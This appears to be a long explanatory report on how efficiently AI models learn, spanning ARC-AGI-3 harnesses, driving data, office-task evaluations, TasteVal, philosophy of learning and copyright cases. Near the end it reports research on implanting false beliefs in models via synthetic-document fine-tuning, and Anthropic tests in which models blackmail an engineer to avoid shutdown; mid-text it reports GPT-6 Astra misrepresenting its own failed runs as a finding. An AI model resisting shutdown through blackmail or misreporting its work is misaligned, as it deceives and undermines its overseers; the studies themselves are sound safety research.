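In July, OpenAI blamed much of GPT-5.6 Sol's low score on the standard harness. After every move, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning but kept its past moves and some brief notes. When the record grew beyond 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest parts. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used summaries instead of deletion, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote only about a sixth as much text.

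The foundation chose a simple shared harness because it makes models from different companies comparable, and because the foundation believes a future general intelligence should be able to decide for itself what to write down. It also had evidence that harnesses can contain a lot of their designers' knowledge. Researchers at Duke University built one while looking at three of the public games. On another public game, TR87, it raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%. On BP35, the score stayed at 0%. BP35 is also hard for people, and only two of 14 testers finished it.

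OpenAI's changes, by contrast, contained no advice about playing games. A person who forgot every thought after each move would probably do badly too, so the provider's harness seems fairer for a comparison with human learning. The standard harness also tests how well a model takes notes. Astra's results suggest that memory mattered more than the amount of reasoning. Across reasoning settings, its score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% with the standard harness and from 96.7% to 99.9% with the provider's harness, even when the settings included no reasoning effort. The foundation now publishes results for both harnesses.

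Researchers have also built harnesses that direct a model to test its ideas more systematically. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced one called Schema, in which the model writes the rules of each game as a program, tests them and plans with them. The later paper *Schema* (2026) reports that the same models scored between 1.2% and 20.2% in a basic harness and between 86.1% and 99.2% with Schema. Claude Fable 5 finished all 25 public games using 57% as many moves as the human baseline.

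*NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) reports a similar jump for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same games, from 13.3% to 85.1%, with a fairly simple harness and about 50 lines of instructions. None of these experiments changed the models' weights, so the models must already have had most of the necessary abilities.

But results on public games may overstate how well a harness would work on other games. The public games are easier than the private ones, and designers can study them while building the harness. Agents that write code may also find information they aren't supposed to have. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* describes such leaks in its earlier harnesses and how the researchers closed them. With the leaks closed, GPT-5.5 scored 58% on the public games, although the same model had scored 0.4% on the foundation's private games with the standard harness.

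The foundation's open competition avoids some of these problems. Entries run offline, on limited hardware, and play games that the entrants have never seen. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 competition with a score of 72.56% in the results published on 4 December, and that the $700,000 grand prize remains unclaimed.

An earlier entry from Tufa Labs led the competition in June (ARC Prize, 2026). It used a small open model that wrote and ran Python code as it played, and the model played worse when the team added hand-made tools. The third-place entry did best with most of its extra components turned off. For these entries at least, detailed human guidance doesn't seem to have been the main reason they did well.

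*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard. Its agents try a few moves at a time to test a hypothesis about a game. They record confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable code in files, which they can consult after the earlier moves have left the context. The system doesn't train weights on the test games. One version used weights from additional reinforcement learning, but everything it learned about a test game was in its context or its files.

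### What models already know

Files and context can explain where a model keeps what it has learned about a game, but not why it needs so few moves to learn it. The foundation argued in its launch paper that the reasoning of current models depends on how well their training covered a subject, while human reasoning "is *not* bound by domain knowledge". The claim about humans is hard to reconcile with Dubey and colleagues' results, since people became 11 times slower when a game's appearance no longer fitted what they knew.

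Astra brings useful knowledge to these games. In one test it could write and run code while playing TU93, a maze-like game with guards and moving patrols. It started with a program for finding routes, then added programs for combat and for predicting the patrols, and wrote another to check its predictions against the screen. Few of the human testers could have written such programs in the time they had, and they weren't given paper for notes. But Astra did nearly as well on the private games without these tools, so ready-made programming techniques can't fully explain its performance.

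Small networks that start from random weights give some idea of what is possible without pretraining. ARC Prize describes CompressARC, which uses no outside data and trains on one puzzle at a time to find the shortest description that fits it. It solves about 20–34% of ARC-AGI-1 and 4% of ARC-AGI-2. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small transformer from scratch in an hour and a half on the public training puzzles and the examples in the test puzzles. The model reached 44% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7% on ARC-AGI-2.

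More recently, Faisal reported that a network with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard. Frieder's system, which uses a pretrained language model with 176 billion parameters, scored 87.22% on the same leaderboard.

A network can therefore learn to solve many of these puzzles without training on text about the world, but systems built on pretrained models do much better. This comparison can't isolate the value of pretraining, because the systems also differ enormously in size and method. The small networks also get relevant experience from the training puzzles, which Vakde notes contain every concept needed for the ARC-AGI-1 test.

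It is also hard to know how unfamiliar the ARC-AGI-3 games are to a model. The designers made the private games to differ from the public ones and rejected new games that were too similar to existing ones. Developers could still generate thousands of other small games with hidden rules and train on those, much as the foundation suspects they did with the earlier puzzles. A model trained this way would still have to discover the rules of each new game, but it would have had a lot of practice at finding such rules. People who have played many video games have a similar but smaller advantage.

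The foundation doesn't consider Astra's result proof of general intelligence. It points out that the games are small and deterministic and have fixed goals. In a deterministic game, the same move in the same situation always has the same effect, so each move is unusually informative. If pressing a key rotates a block once, the player can usually rely on it to do so again, whereas a salesperson who loses a customer after trying a new approach can't tell from one case whether the approach was to blame. The games are also turn-based, so a model can think for as long as it needs before each move.

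## Learning to drive and to do office work

Driving is much less forgiving than the ARC-AGI-3 games because traffic doesn't wait while a driver thinks, and a manoeuvre that worked yesterday can fail today. People who think machines learn inefficiently often cite driving, because a teenager can learn it in a few dozen hours, while Waymo and Tesla have worked on it for years with enormous amounts of data.

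### Miles on the road

Dwarkesh Patel estimates that a teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Knoche cites about 200 million miles that Waymo's cars have driven autonomously on public roads, and 10 billion miles that Tesla's customers have driven with its Full Self-Driving software while supervising it. Waymo also trains its software on billions of miles in a simulator, which generates the data that a car's cameras and laser sensors would pick up. The table converts miles to hours at an assumed 30 miles an hour and compares the results with the 20 hours of practice and with the roughly 93,000 hours that a 16-year-old has spent awake.

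| Machine experience | Hours | Compared with 20 hours of practice | Compared with 16 years awake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, public roads | 6.7 million | 330,000 times | 70 times |
| Waymo, each billion simulated miles | 33 million | 1.7 million times | 360 times |
| Tesla, supervised by customers | 330 million | 17 million times | 3,600 times |

If the teenager needs 50 hours of practice, the ratios in the third column fall by a factor of 2.5, which changes little. Counting the teenager's whole life lowers them much more. Patel says that even with the whole life counted, Waymo and Tesla have needed 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data as the teenager. Tesla's total fits this claim, but Waymo's road miles are far too few.

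Neither total measures how much data a network needs to drive. Tesla's is fifty times Waymo's largely because Tesla sells its cars to the public. Tesla's total counts miles driven with the software, and the company may have trained on only a small part of them. Neither company has much reason to find out how few miles would have been enough, since more data from cars already on the road is cheap compared with a serious crash. The level of performance also differs, since someone who has just passed the driving test still has a lot to learn, and a taxi company could hardly operate at that standard.

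### Using a lifetime of experience

Byrnes accepts Knoche's point that the teenager starts with nearly two decades of other experience, but replies with a thought experiment. Suppose developers gave a general learning algorithm the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, with videos to watch and books to read, and then let it drive a real car for 30 hours with minimal instruction. According to Byrnes, no known algorithm would then be able to drive like a person. If one could, he argues, somebody would already have used it, because this would have been far easier than what Waymo and Tesla have done.

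That conclusion is based on the absence of a success, and it is only as strong as the assumption that the experiment would be easy. Knoche disputes that assumption but concedes that a few ideas are still missing, especially about how to learn a model of the world that transfers to new situations.

Some existing systems do parts of what Byrnes describes. EfficientZero V2 starts from random weights and learns each Atari game from about two hours of play. It builds a model that predicts the results of its actions, simulates a sample of possible actions before each move, and spends most of its simulations on the promising ones. Later it goes back over its recorded play with the improved model and learns more from it. Knoche reports that EfficientZero V2 beat the human score on 15 of 26 games. On Private Eye, a game that has rare rewards and requires a lot of exploring, it scored about 100 points,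 compared with about 70,000 for people.

Another system, Dreamer 4, learned to obtain diamonds in the game Minecraft from recordings alone. It had 2,500 hours of video with a record of the players' key presses and mouse movements. In a separate test, only 100 hours of the video included those records, and the system still gained most of its ability to predict the effects of actions. This resembles a long period of watching followed by a short period of practice. But the videos showed the same game the system had to play, whereas Byrnes's learner would have to use its experience of other things to learn to drive.

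Knoche gives a 60% chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2, perhaps with a few other known techniques, could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. If that means driving around the clock, it is about 17,500 hours, which is nearly 600 times the teenager's 30 hours of practice but less than a fifth of the time the teenager has spent awake. So even if Knoche is right, Byrnes could point out that the machine needed hundreds of times more driving, and Knoche could answer that it had less experience overall.

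### The computer in the car

The enlarged system would not fit in a car. Tesla's Hardware 4 computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion weights at 4 bits each. The brain has thousands of times as many synapses. Smaller networks need more data, so Knoche thinks their small size is probably a dominant reason why self-driving systems seem so inefficient. Any given computer also limits how reliable these systems can become.

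This is plausible for the software that the companies ship, but it doesn't fully answer Byrnes, who anticipated and rejected the objection. A network too big for a car could still run in a data centre and learn to drive in a simulator. If size were the only obstacle, researchers could show it learning to drive there in 30 hours and leave fitting it into a car for later.

Patel's example of robots raises the same difficulty. A person can learn within hours to control a humanoid robot or a robot arm remotely, while AI systems trained on millions of hours of demonstrations still can't do complex, open-ended work with such machines. The person and the AI system control the same body, so the robot's mechanics can't explain the difference. A large network wouldn't have to fit inside the robot either, because it could also control the robot remotely if the connection was fast enough. But people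 bring a lifetime of using their own hands, so the example is better evidence of the value of that experience than of how people acquired it.

### What it takes to teach an office skill

A pretrained model starts an office task with far more relevant knowledge than a driving network has when it starts to drive, but Patel argues that the pretrained model still learns each new skill very inefficiently. His evidence is the industry that sells training data to AI developers. Companies such as Mercor and Surge advertise for specialists to convert old documents into polished Word files, lawyers to write realistic securities filings, and consultants to write sample market research. Patel estimates that each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, who produce examples, explain their reasoning and write rubrics (lists of criteria for grading an answer). He says the industry already earns billions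 of dollars a year.

The model then practises on these tasks through reinforcement learning. In a common method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), it makes many attempts at the same task and a grader scores each one. Training then uses the difference from the group's average:

advantage of an attempt = (its score − average score of the group) / spread of the scores

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage, meaning a score above the group's average, more likely and the others less likely. If every attempt fails, all the scores are the same and the model learns nothing. For a model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, a group of 1,000 attempts has only about a 10% chance of including a success. If expert examples raise the success rate to 1 in 100, a group of 100 has about a 63% chance. Developers therefore need both expert examples and a great deal of practice.

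The experts' tasks, examples and rubrics are outside data, while the model's attempts are its own practice, like AlphaZero's games against itself. If we count only outside data, a student and a model working on the same textbook problem have each received one problem, however often they attempt it.

Job advertisements also show what developers buy, which may be much more than a model needs to become competent. A developer selling to millions of customers needs its model to handle many kinds of Word document with few mistakes. Hiring another hundred experts may also cost less than testing whether fewer would be enough. Measuring sample efficiency would require data on how performance on a skill rose with the number of examples, which developers rarely publish.

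Patel also notes, as indirect evidence, that open models were only about four months behind the best closed ones when he wrote. He thinks competitors catch up quickly because they can train on a leading model's answers but can't learn its training methods from them. That would make data the main source of progress. But developers also learn about methods from published research and from people who change jobs, so a short delay is weak evidence about whether data or methods matter more.

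### Does practice carry over to other tasks?

Patel compares current models to Frankenstein's monster, sewn together from a vast number of separately prepared examples. If that is right, training on securities filings should do little to improve a model's market research. In the translation experiment described earlier, reinforcement learning on some languages improved a model's use of reference material for unrelated ones, which is more transfer than the comparison suggests. But those were all translation tasks, and the translations were still poor.

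Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe tests on Slay the Spire, a strategy game nearly ten years old, and on its 2026 sequel. GPT-6 Astra won 17% of its games at the original's hardest setting and 35% at the sequel's hardest setting, which is easier. Top human players win an estimated 85% and 95%, respectively. The model knew much less about the sequel, so its ability didn't come only from having read about the particular game. However, the sequel is similar to the original, and the result doesn't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of pretraining.

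Outsiders usually cannot tell whether a commercial model improved at a task because of transfer or because of new training data for that task. To find out, researchers would have to train a model on one office skill, measure its progress on others, and know everything else it had trained on. Developers could do this but have little commercial reason to publish the results.

### A test on real office tasks

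The research group Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, because work done inside one organization is less likely to appear in a model's training data. In the October 2026 round, six models received 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background information as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task, with no human help.

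*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average, where 100% would mean that Epoch could hand over the task. Models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that required judgment or learning a pattern from examples. For instance, Fable 5.1 saw many examples of Epoch's graphic style and still produced a cluttered chart.

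In a small experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then mistakenly presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities.

The November round included newer models. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the standard for employees, not even the two that lead Epoch's own index of AI capabilities.

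The tests are good evidence that these models couldn't yet take over the tasks unaided, but much weaker evidence about learning. The models were judged by the standard expected of an employee, and no new employees did the same tasks under the same conditions. A capable person with one attempt, no feedback and nobody to ask might also fail on the first day. People are useful in such jobs partly because they improve with practice, which a test with a single attempt can't measure.

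The poor results at picking up patterns from examples do bear on in-context learning. Models that can work out the rules of a small game from its responses may still miss what a set of good charts has in common. A failed move in a game is immediately apparent, but a cluttered chart looks finished to a designer who doesn't already know what is wrong with it.

### Choosing experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how efficiently models and people learn from feedback when they choose their own experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn created eight AI research tasks, such as selecting pretraining data or modelling human preferences, and kept the details secret so that models couldn't train on them. In each task, a researcher, either a model or a person, described an experiment in words. A separate AI agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, wrote the code, ran it and reported the results, and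 the researcher then chose the next experiment. This separates skill at choosing experiments from programming skill.

Each run could use up to 40 hours on one H100, a powerful AI chip, within a total of 120 hours. The 24 human experts had research experience in their task's subject and recently worked at organizations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They first spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the subject, and they couldn't use AI to plan experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard for the models.

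To compare two runs, Jaffe and Sherburn took the final score of the weaker one and checked how quickly the stronger one had reached it:

efficiency of the model = expert's chip hours / model's chip hours for the same score

If the model needed only 20 hours to reach the score the expert had after all 40, the model was twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of 20 models, was on average 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, mostly because results varied greatly between tasks. Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight tasks, but excluding that task for everyone barely changed the result. OpenAI's o1, from 2024, had an efficiency of only 0.07.

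This measures learning from limited experience, since each experiment uses up part of a fixed budget and the researcher has to decide what to conclude from it. As in the ARC-AGI-3 games, the models learned without changing their weights, and the measure excludes the computation spent on thinking. Letting Opus 5.0 reason more between experiments appeared to raise its efficiency further. Even so, a run with Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including the expert's pay.

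The measure also leaves out what each researcher already knew. Opus 5.5 had presumably read much more about machine learning than any of the experts. That prior knowledge may help it guess better what will work, so that it needs fewer experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn did find that newer models were better at predicting experimental results. TasteVal therefore shows that a model can learn very efficiently after pretraining, but it can't show that pretraining itself has become efficient.

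The strongest people were still better at judging whether a result meant anything. They began by measuring how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random start. Astra also made its mistake in Epoch's test by not questioning a result. Such mistakes probably matter less in TasteVal because every submission gets a clear and fairly reliable score.

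To test what happens without that score, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method from Opus 5.0 on four of the tasks and left it to work out how to measure progress. Its efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with only four tasks the drop could be due to chance. The experts weren't tested without the score, so their efficiency might have fallen too. The drop fits the difference between the two tests. Models do very well when they get quick feedback, and less well when they have to judge their own work.

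TasteVal also provides some evidence of transfer. No solutions to its tasks existed online, and Jaffe and Sherburn suggest that the improvement may come from general progress, because developers may not yet be training directly for the skill. But AI research is the work that developers know best and most want to automate, so related training data are probably plentiful.

### When inefficient training pays

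A company that wants to automate a task cares about its total cost, which includes much more than training data:

cost per use = cost of teaching the skill / number of uses + cost of running the model

Suppose teaching a model a skill costs $20 million. Over a billion uses, this adds two cents to the cost of each use. If only 50 employees of one company use the skill, once a week each, it adds about $7,700 to the cost of each use in the first year. The model's sample efficiency is the same in both cases, but it hardly matters in the first.

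Patel imagines a programmer who has to read every public repository on GitHub, a site where people share code, before becoming competent. Nobody would pay to train this person, who would spend much of a lifetime reading and could then work on only one project at a time. A model can do the reading quickly, and its copies can work on many projects at once. Knoche therefore thinks that automation could still be rapid even if models always needed a hundred times as much data as people.

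The argument is convincing for common tasks that stay the same, but much less so for others. Rare tasks have few users to share the cost and few experts to write examples. When tasks change quickly, the training data may be out of date before developers recover its cost. Private tasks depend on files and habits that a company won't give to an AI developer, or that no other customer could use. Knoche accepts that people keep an advantage where automation would cost more than their wages and the work changes faster than models can adapt.

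In-context learning could let a model handle many of these cases without new training, because it can read a company's files. Epoch's tasks were a fair example of such work, and a person still had to check and fix the models' output. But models are improving. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from its October test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

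Patel thinks software engineering is one of the jobs in which people regularly face unfamiliar problems. He would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than when he wrote in 2026, largely because AI makes their work more valuable.

According to Patel, the laboratories plan to handle jobs like these by automating AI research first and then having the automated researchers solve sample efficiency. TasteVal tests part of that plan. Using a model to check the literature, Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 of the models' final submissions by how new their methods were. The more efficient runs mostly combined published techniques, and none introduced a new component. The experts didn't introduce one either, and 72% of their submissions were also combinations. Current models already do the right kind of work if Knoche is right that the missing pieces are mostly familiar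 ideas that nobody has yet combined at scale. But if Sutskever and Byrnes are right that a principle is missing, the models would have to find something that neither they nor the experts looked for in 40 hours on a single chip.

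## Whether training is learning or indoctrination

On tests such as TasteVal, a model counts as learning if its results improve with experience. Some philosophers set a much higher standard. Even if models do learn, their training could be closer to indoctrination than to education. The answer depends partly on definitions and partly on facts about trained models, especially whether they give up a belief when given good reasons against it.

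### Two definitions of learning

The computer scientist Tom Mitchell gave a well-known thin definition of learning in 1997. A program learns from experience E, for a class of tasks T and a performance measure P, if its performance at T, as measured by P, improves with E. For a program that learns checkers, T is playing checkers, P is its ability to win, and E is the games it plays against itself. By this definition, slow improvement still counts as learning, and sample efficiency is roughly the rate at which performance improves with experience. Researchers can therefore compare people and machines without deciding whether either understands anything.

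Kodelja tests the thin definition on a very simple case, a checkers program that Arthur Samuel described in 1959. One version only stored the board positions it had encountered, with a score for each. It soon imitated master play in the opening and avoided most of the obvious traps in the endgame, but it still played the middle game poorly. Kodelja argues that if this rote learning is as real as a person's, more advanced programs must really learn too.

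The comparison with rote learning in people is the weak step in the argument. The philosopher D. W. Hamlyn, whom Kodelja cites, held that even a pupil who learns by rote has to understand what is going on. A child who memorizes the multiplication table knows that the entries are answers to questions about numbers, and Samuel's program had no comparable knowledge. Hamlyn also denied that conditioning is a form of learning. On this view, learning has to produce knowledge, and a change in behaviour counts as learning only if it results from that knowledge.

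Selmer Bringsjord and colleagues defend a still more demanding definition. They hold that an agent has really learned a mathematical function only if it understands the function's formal definition, can produce the right value for any input, and can prove that its values are correct. Outside mathematics, they require a justified true belief, meaning that the agent believes something true and can state a justification that others can inspect.

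Bringsjord and colleagues concluded that no existing form of machine learning qualified as real learning. Some of their conditions rule out fewer systems now than in 2018, because current models can compute values and write proofs that a proof checker accepts. They also described real learning in creative writing as producing stories over and over and learning from the reactions, and found it hard to imagine even future machines doing this. The BabyLM entry whose stories a larger model rewarded did roughly this on a small scale. Their argument now depends mostly on whether such models understand a definition or a story, which is still an open question.

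The demanding definition also excludes a lot of human learning. Most adults who believe that the Earth orbits the Sun learned it from someone else and couldn't give a justification that would satisfy an astronomer. We also say that a pupil learned something at school even if it was false. The philosopher Israel Scheffler pointed out that such a pupil comes to believe it without coming to know it.

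Critics who call "machine learning" a misnomer focus more on agency. They draw on theories that treat learning as something an agent does, often with other people. Pretraining fits these theories badly because the network doesn't choose what it reads and has no purpose in reading it. The objection is much weaker when a model works out an unfamiliar game or picks its next research experiment, because its choices then determine what it can find out.

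Kodelja concluded in 2019 that machine learning is learning, but only at the level of animal learning and the lower forms of human learning. That still seems reasonable for pretraining, but it poorly describes a model that infers a new game's rules in about as few moves as people do.

### The comparison with reading in copyright law

In June 2025, two judges of the same federal court in California ruled on whether AI companies may train models on books without the authors' permission. American law allows some unlicensed copying as "fair use". Courts weigh four factors, including the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original. Copying for a new purpose, which lawyers call "transformative", is more likely to qualify.

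In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the authors who sued argued that training Claude on their books was like using the books to train a person to read and write, and that they should be able to forbid it. Judge William Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accepted the comparison for the sake of argument in his *Order on Fair Use* (2025), but drew the opposite conclusion. He reasoned that readers may have to pay to get hold of a book, but that it would be unthinkable to charge them each time they reread it, remember it or draw on it in their own writing. The authors also feared an explosion of competing books. Alsup replied that teaching schoolchildren to write well would have the same effect, and that copyright doesn't protect authors from this sort of competition.

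Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vincent Chhabria called this an "inapt analogy". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying the Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025) explains that one person with a language model could produce countless competing works in a tiny fraction of the usual time, which no schoolchild can do.

In the Meta case, law professors who supported the writers suing Meta used the comparison with human reading against the company. They argued that training on a book is like reading it. On that view, Meta copied the books for their ordinary purpose, and the copying wasn't transformative. Chhabria rejected this because a model predicts missing words and adjusts to its errors billions or trillions of times, which is not how a person reads. He added that Meta was making a tool for anyone to use, which could multiply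 creative expression far more than teaching individual people does.

The judge, who rejected the comparison with reading, found that both differences helped Meta on the question of purpose. But the second counted against AI companies on market harm, because the same multiplication could flood the market. People who accepted the comparison disagreed about its legal consequences.

Both companies won on training. Chhabria ruled for Meta because the thirteen authors had presented no evidence that its models would dilute the market for their books, but he added that the ruling did not make Meta's training lawful in general. Alsup treated piracy separately, and held that Anthropic had no right to keep a permanent library of the more than seven million pirated copies it had downloaded. According to Hogan Lovells' *Bartz et al. v. Anthropic PBC*, that case settled in August 2025 for about $1.5 billion,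 and the settlement covers only past liability for pirated works.

Both judges drew criticism. *Fair Use Decision Fumbles Training Analysis but Sends Clear Piracy Message*, from the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders, calls Alsup's schoolchildren comparison absurd, given how fast models work and how much they can memorize. Alsup did assume that the models memorized the books almost word for word, but his ruling relied on the fact that nobody alleged Claude had passed infringing copies on to users. Authors Alliance's *Meta Wins on Fair Use for Now, but Court Leaves Door Open* (2025) objects to Chhabria's reasoning, arguing that AI has so far tended to enhance human work more than replace it.

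The law may still change. MediaPost's *Authors Seek To Appeal Pro-Meta Ruling Over AI Training* (2026) reports that the authors asked Chhabria in June 2026 to authorize an appeal. They argue that courts have already ruled differently on a novel question, according to Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*. In a separate dispute over content from the legal database Westlaw, a federal appeals court ruled against a defunct research startup. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* notes that the judges stressed that this was not a generative AI case, though lawyers expect others to test the ruling's reasoning in AI cases soon.

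The courts can decide these questions without settling what learning is. Chhabria's worry about the market would also apply to a machine that learned exactly as a child does, if it wrote quickly and its owner could copy it.

### Four tests of indoctrination

Even if training counts as learning, it might be indoctrination, since people can learn through indoctrination as well as through education. Philosophers of education have proposed four main ways to tell the two apart, and each faces a well-known kind of counterexample.

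| Test | Teaching is indoctrination if | Difficult case |
|---|---|---|
| Method | it bypasses the pupils' reason, for example through drill or by hiding opposing views | Children learn the multiplication table by drill |
| Content | it presents doctrines, such as a contested political creed, as certain | A teacher makes pupils unable to question an ordinary historical claim |
| Intention | the teacher wants pupils to believe something regardless of the evidence | A sincere believer thinks the evidence is all on one side |
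| Outcome | pupils can't or won't weigh reasons against what they believe | A pupil stays open-minded despite the teacher's best efforts |

Ivan Snook defended the intention test in 1972. Eamonn Callan and Dylan Arena argued for the outcome test in 2009, with the outcome being closed-mindedness, in which someone is too attached to a belief to weigh contrary reasons fairly. Rebecca Taylor also made closed-mindedness central in 2017 but looked beyond the individual teacher, arguing that many people with authority can produce it together even if none of them would have done so alone.

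Callan and Arena describe an emotional attachment, and it is unclear what would correspond to this in a model. Researchers can still test the model's behaviour by checking whether it gives up a belief when given good reasons against it.

### Beliefs that researchers implanted

A direct test requires a belief whose origin is known. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) created such beliefs by teaching 24 false claims, one at a time, to Llama 3.3 70B. For each claim, a language model wrote news articles, textbook passages and other documents from a world in which the claim was true. The researchers fine-tuned Llama on 40,000 of these documents, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. For comparison, they had a model write 20 prompts that asserted each claim as convincingly as possible, and used the most effective one.

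One false claim was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The researchers tested for the belief with indirect tasks, such as writing software for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. Fine-tuned models used most of the false claims in such tasks, and so did models that had only read them in a prompt.

When challenged, the prompted models often gave in, but the fine-tuned ones mostly kept their beliefs and often argued back with details from the invented documents. In one test, the researchers told the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. In another, a different model argued against the claim for four turns and pointed out contradictions. Longer reasoning made almost no difference to Qwen3-32B, which was also tested. In one case it recalled that 350°F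 was the common advice but still settled on 450°F. It rarely reversed a conclusion it had reached early in its reasoning.

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tried to combine the two methods. The researchers trained a model on documents, each paired with a block of text stating the fact the document assumed, so that the model would learn to treat facts in such a block as true. This worked better than an ordinary prompt, but the model still abandoned the beliefs when someone challenged them over several turns. Beliefs held up better when they came from training on 10,000 documents about a single fact.

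Firmness alone doesn't show that a model is closed-minded, though the fine-tuned models might seem indoctrinated by the outcome test. The model was trained on 40,000 documents that agreed with one another, and four turns of argument from an unknown speaker are weak evidence by comparison. A model that stopped believing the Earth is round after four turns would be a worse reasoner. Slocum and colleagues treat resistance to challenge as one sign of genuine belief. To distinguish confidence from closed-mindedness, researchers would have to vary the strength of the contrary evidence and see whether the model's confidence falls as that evidence gets stronger.

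The warning about fine-tuning comes closest to such a test because it challenges the source of the belief. It lowered the model's belief only slightly, whereas a careful person who heard that a recent lesson was false would probably doubt that lesson much more. But the model may have been unable to tell which of its beliefs were recent. People usually remember where they learned something surprising, and training leaves a model with no reliable record of where it learned things.

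Prior knowledge gave the models some protection against false teaching. Beliefs that contradicted basic facts about the world were brittle. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but recognized it as false when asked to find the error in a text. Prior expectations also seemed to influence models more than people in the experiment with the invented chess ranking, though the evidence for this was limited.

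This protection is weakest for plausible claims about recent events. The researchers trained a simple classifier on a smaller model's internal activity to separate true statements from implanted falsehoods. It caught most of the falsehoods but missed all those about events after the model's original training data ended, and three of the five about somewhat earlier events. Its successes don't prove that the model disbelieved the falsehoods, because the classifier might have detected the unusual style of the invented documents.

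The researchers chose claims they knew to be false, taught them through one-sided documents and hoped the beliefs would survive challenge. The content test alone would not count this as indoctrination, because a belief about cake temperatures is hardly a doctrine. This is a good reason not to rely on that test by itself.

### Pretraining on texts that disagree

The invented documents all supported the same claim, whereas pretraining mixes texts that contradict one another on almost every disputed subject. To predict both astrologers and astronomers well, a model must learn what each group would say and how each answers the other. Pretraining as a whole is therefore not well described as one-sided teaching, which is the usual complaint about indoctrination as a method. It can still look like indoctrination because each step moves the weights toward whatever the text contains, true or false,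 without the network first evaluating it.

The content test is also inconclusive, since the data include most of the world's doctrines along with much of the criticism of them. The intention test more clearly favors learning, because developers want the model to predict text well and seldom need it to believe a particular claim whatever the evidence. A developer who removed one side of a dispute from the data to instill such a belief would be closer to indoctrination.

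The outcome depends on how a model resolves conflicts in its data. Slocum and colleagues cite earlier work in which models tended to adopt the more frequent claim or the one from a more trustworthy-looking source. Sensible people also judge sources, but relying on frequency is less sensible, because a popular mistake can appear thousands of times while its correction appears once. Pretraining can therefore leave a model with a stubborn error. If nobody intended the error, it would not be indoctrination under Snook's test, but under Taylor's approach we would still ask which institutions filled the data with it and whether they made it harder to question.

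### Values that a developer chooses

After pretraining, developers do train a model towards specific aims for its behaviour. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for Claude, and says that the document plays a crucial role in training. *The Moral Education of an Alien Mind* (Rozenshtein, 2026) points out that the constitution makes Anthropic's "legitimate decision-making processes" the final authority, above the businesses that deploy Claude and the people who use it.

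Many of these values are contestable, which is a concern under the content test. Whether there is also a concern under the intention test depends on what Anthropic wants its authority to achieve. Schools decide how pupils must behave in class, and this isn't indoctrination as long as pupils may think the rules are wrong. A developer could likewise require a model to follow a rule but leave it free to argue against it. Training the model to find the rule correct whatever anyone says would come much closer to Snook's definition.

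Anthropic has compared several training methods. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports how often versions of Claude Sonnet 4 trained on different data misbehaved in three fictional dilemmas. In each dilemma, the model could reach its goal by doing something unethical, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down.

| Additional training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
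|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of good behaviour in similar dilemmas | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar examples that also discuss ethics and values | about 29 million tokens | about 3% |
| More of these | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma themselves | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

In the second and third rows, the assistant always resisted the temptation, but the better examples more often explained why. To produce them, the researchers added instructions to the prompt when generating the answers and removed those instructions before training. The number of examples doesn't explain the difference in results, because the results changed little when the researchers limited each set to 8,000.

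The advice in the last row was much less like the test, because the user faced the dilemma and the assistant only discussed it. Yet training on it worked as well as training on about 28 times as much text that closely resembled the test. It also gave better results on a separate, broader audit of the model's behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on dilemmas similar to the test, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

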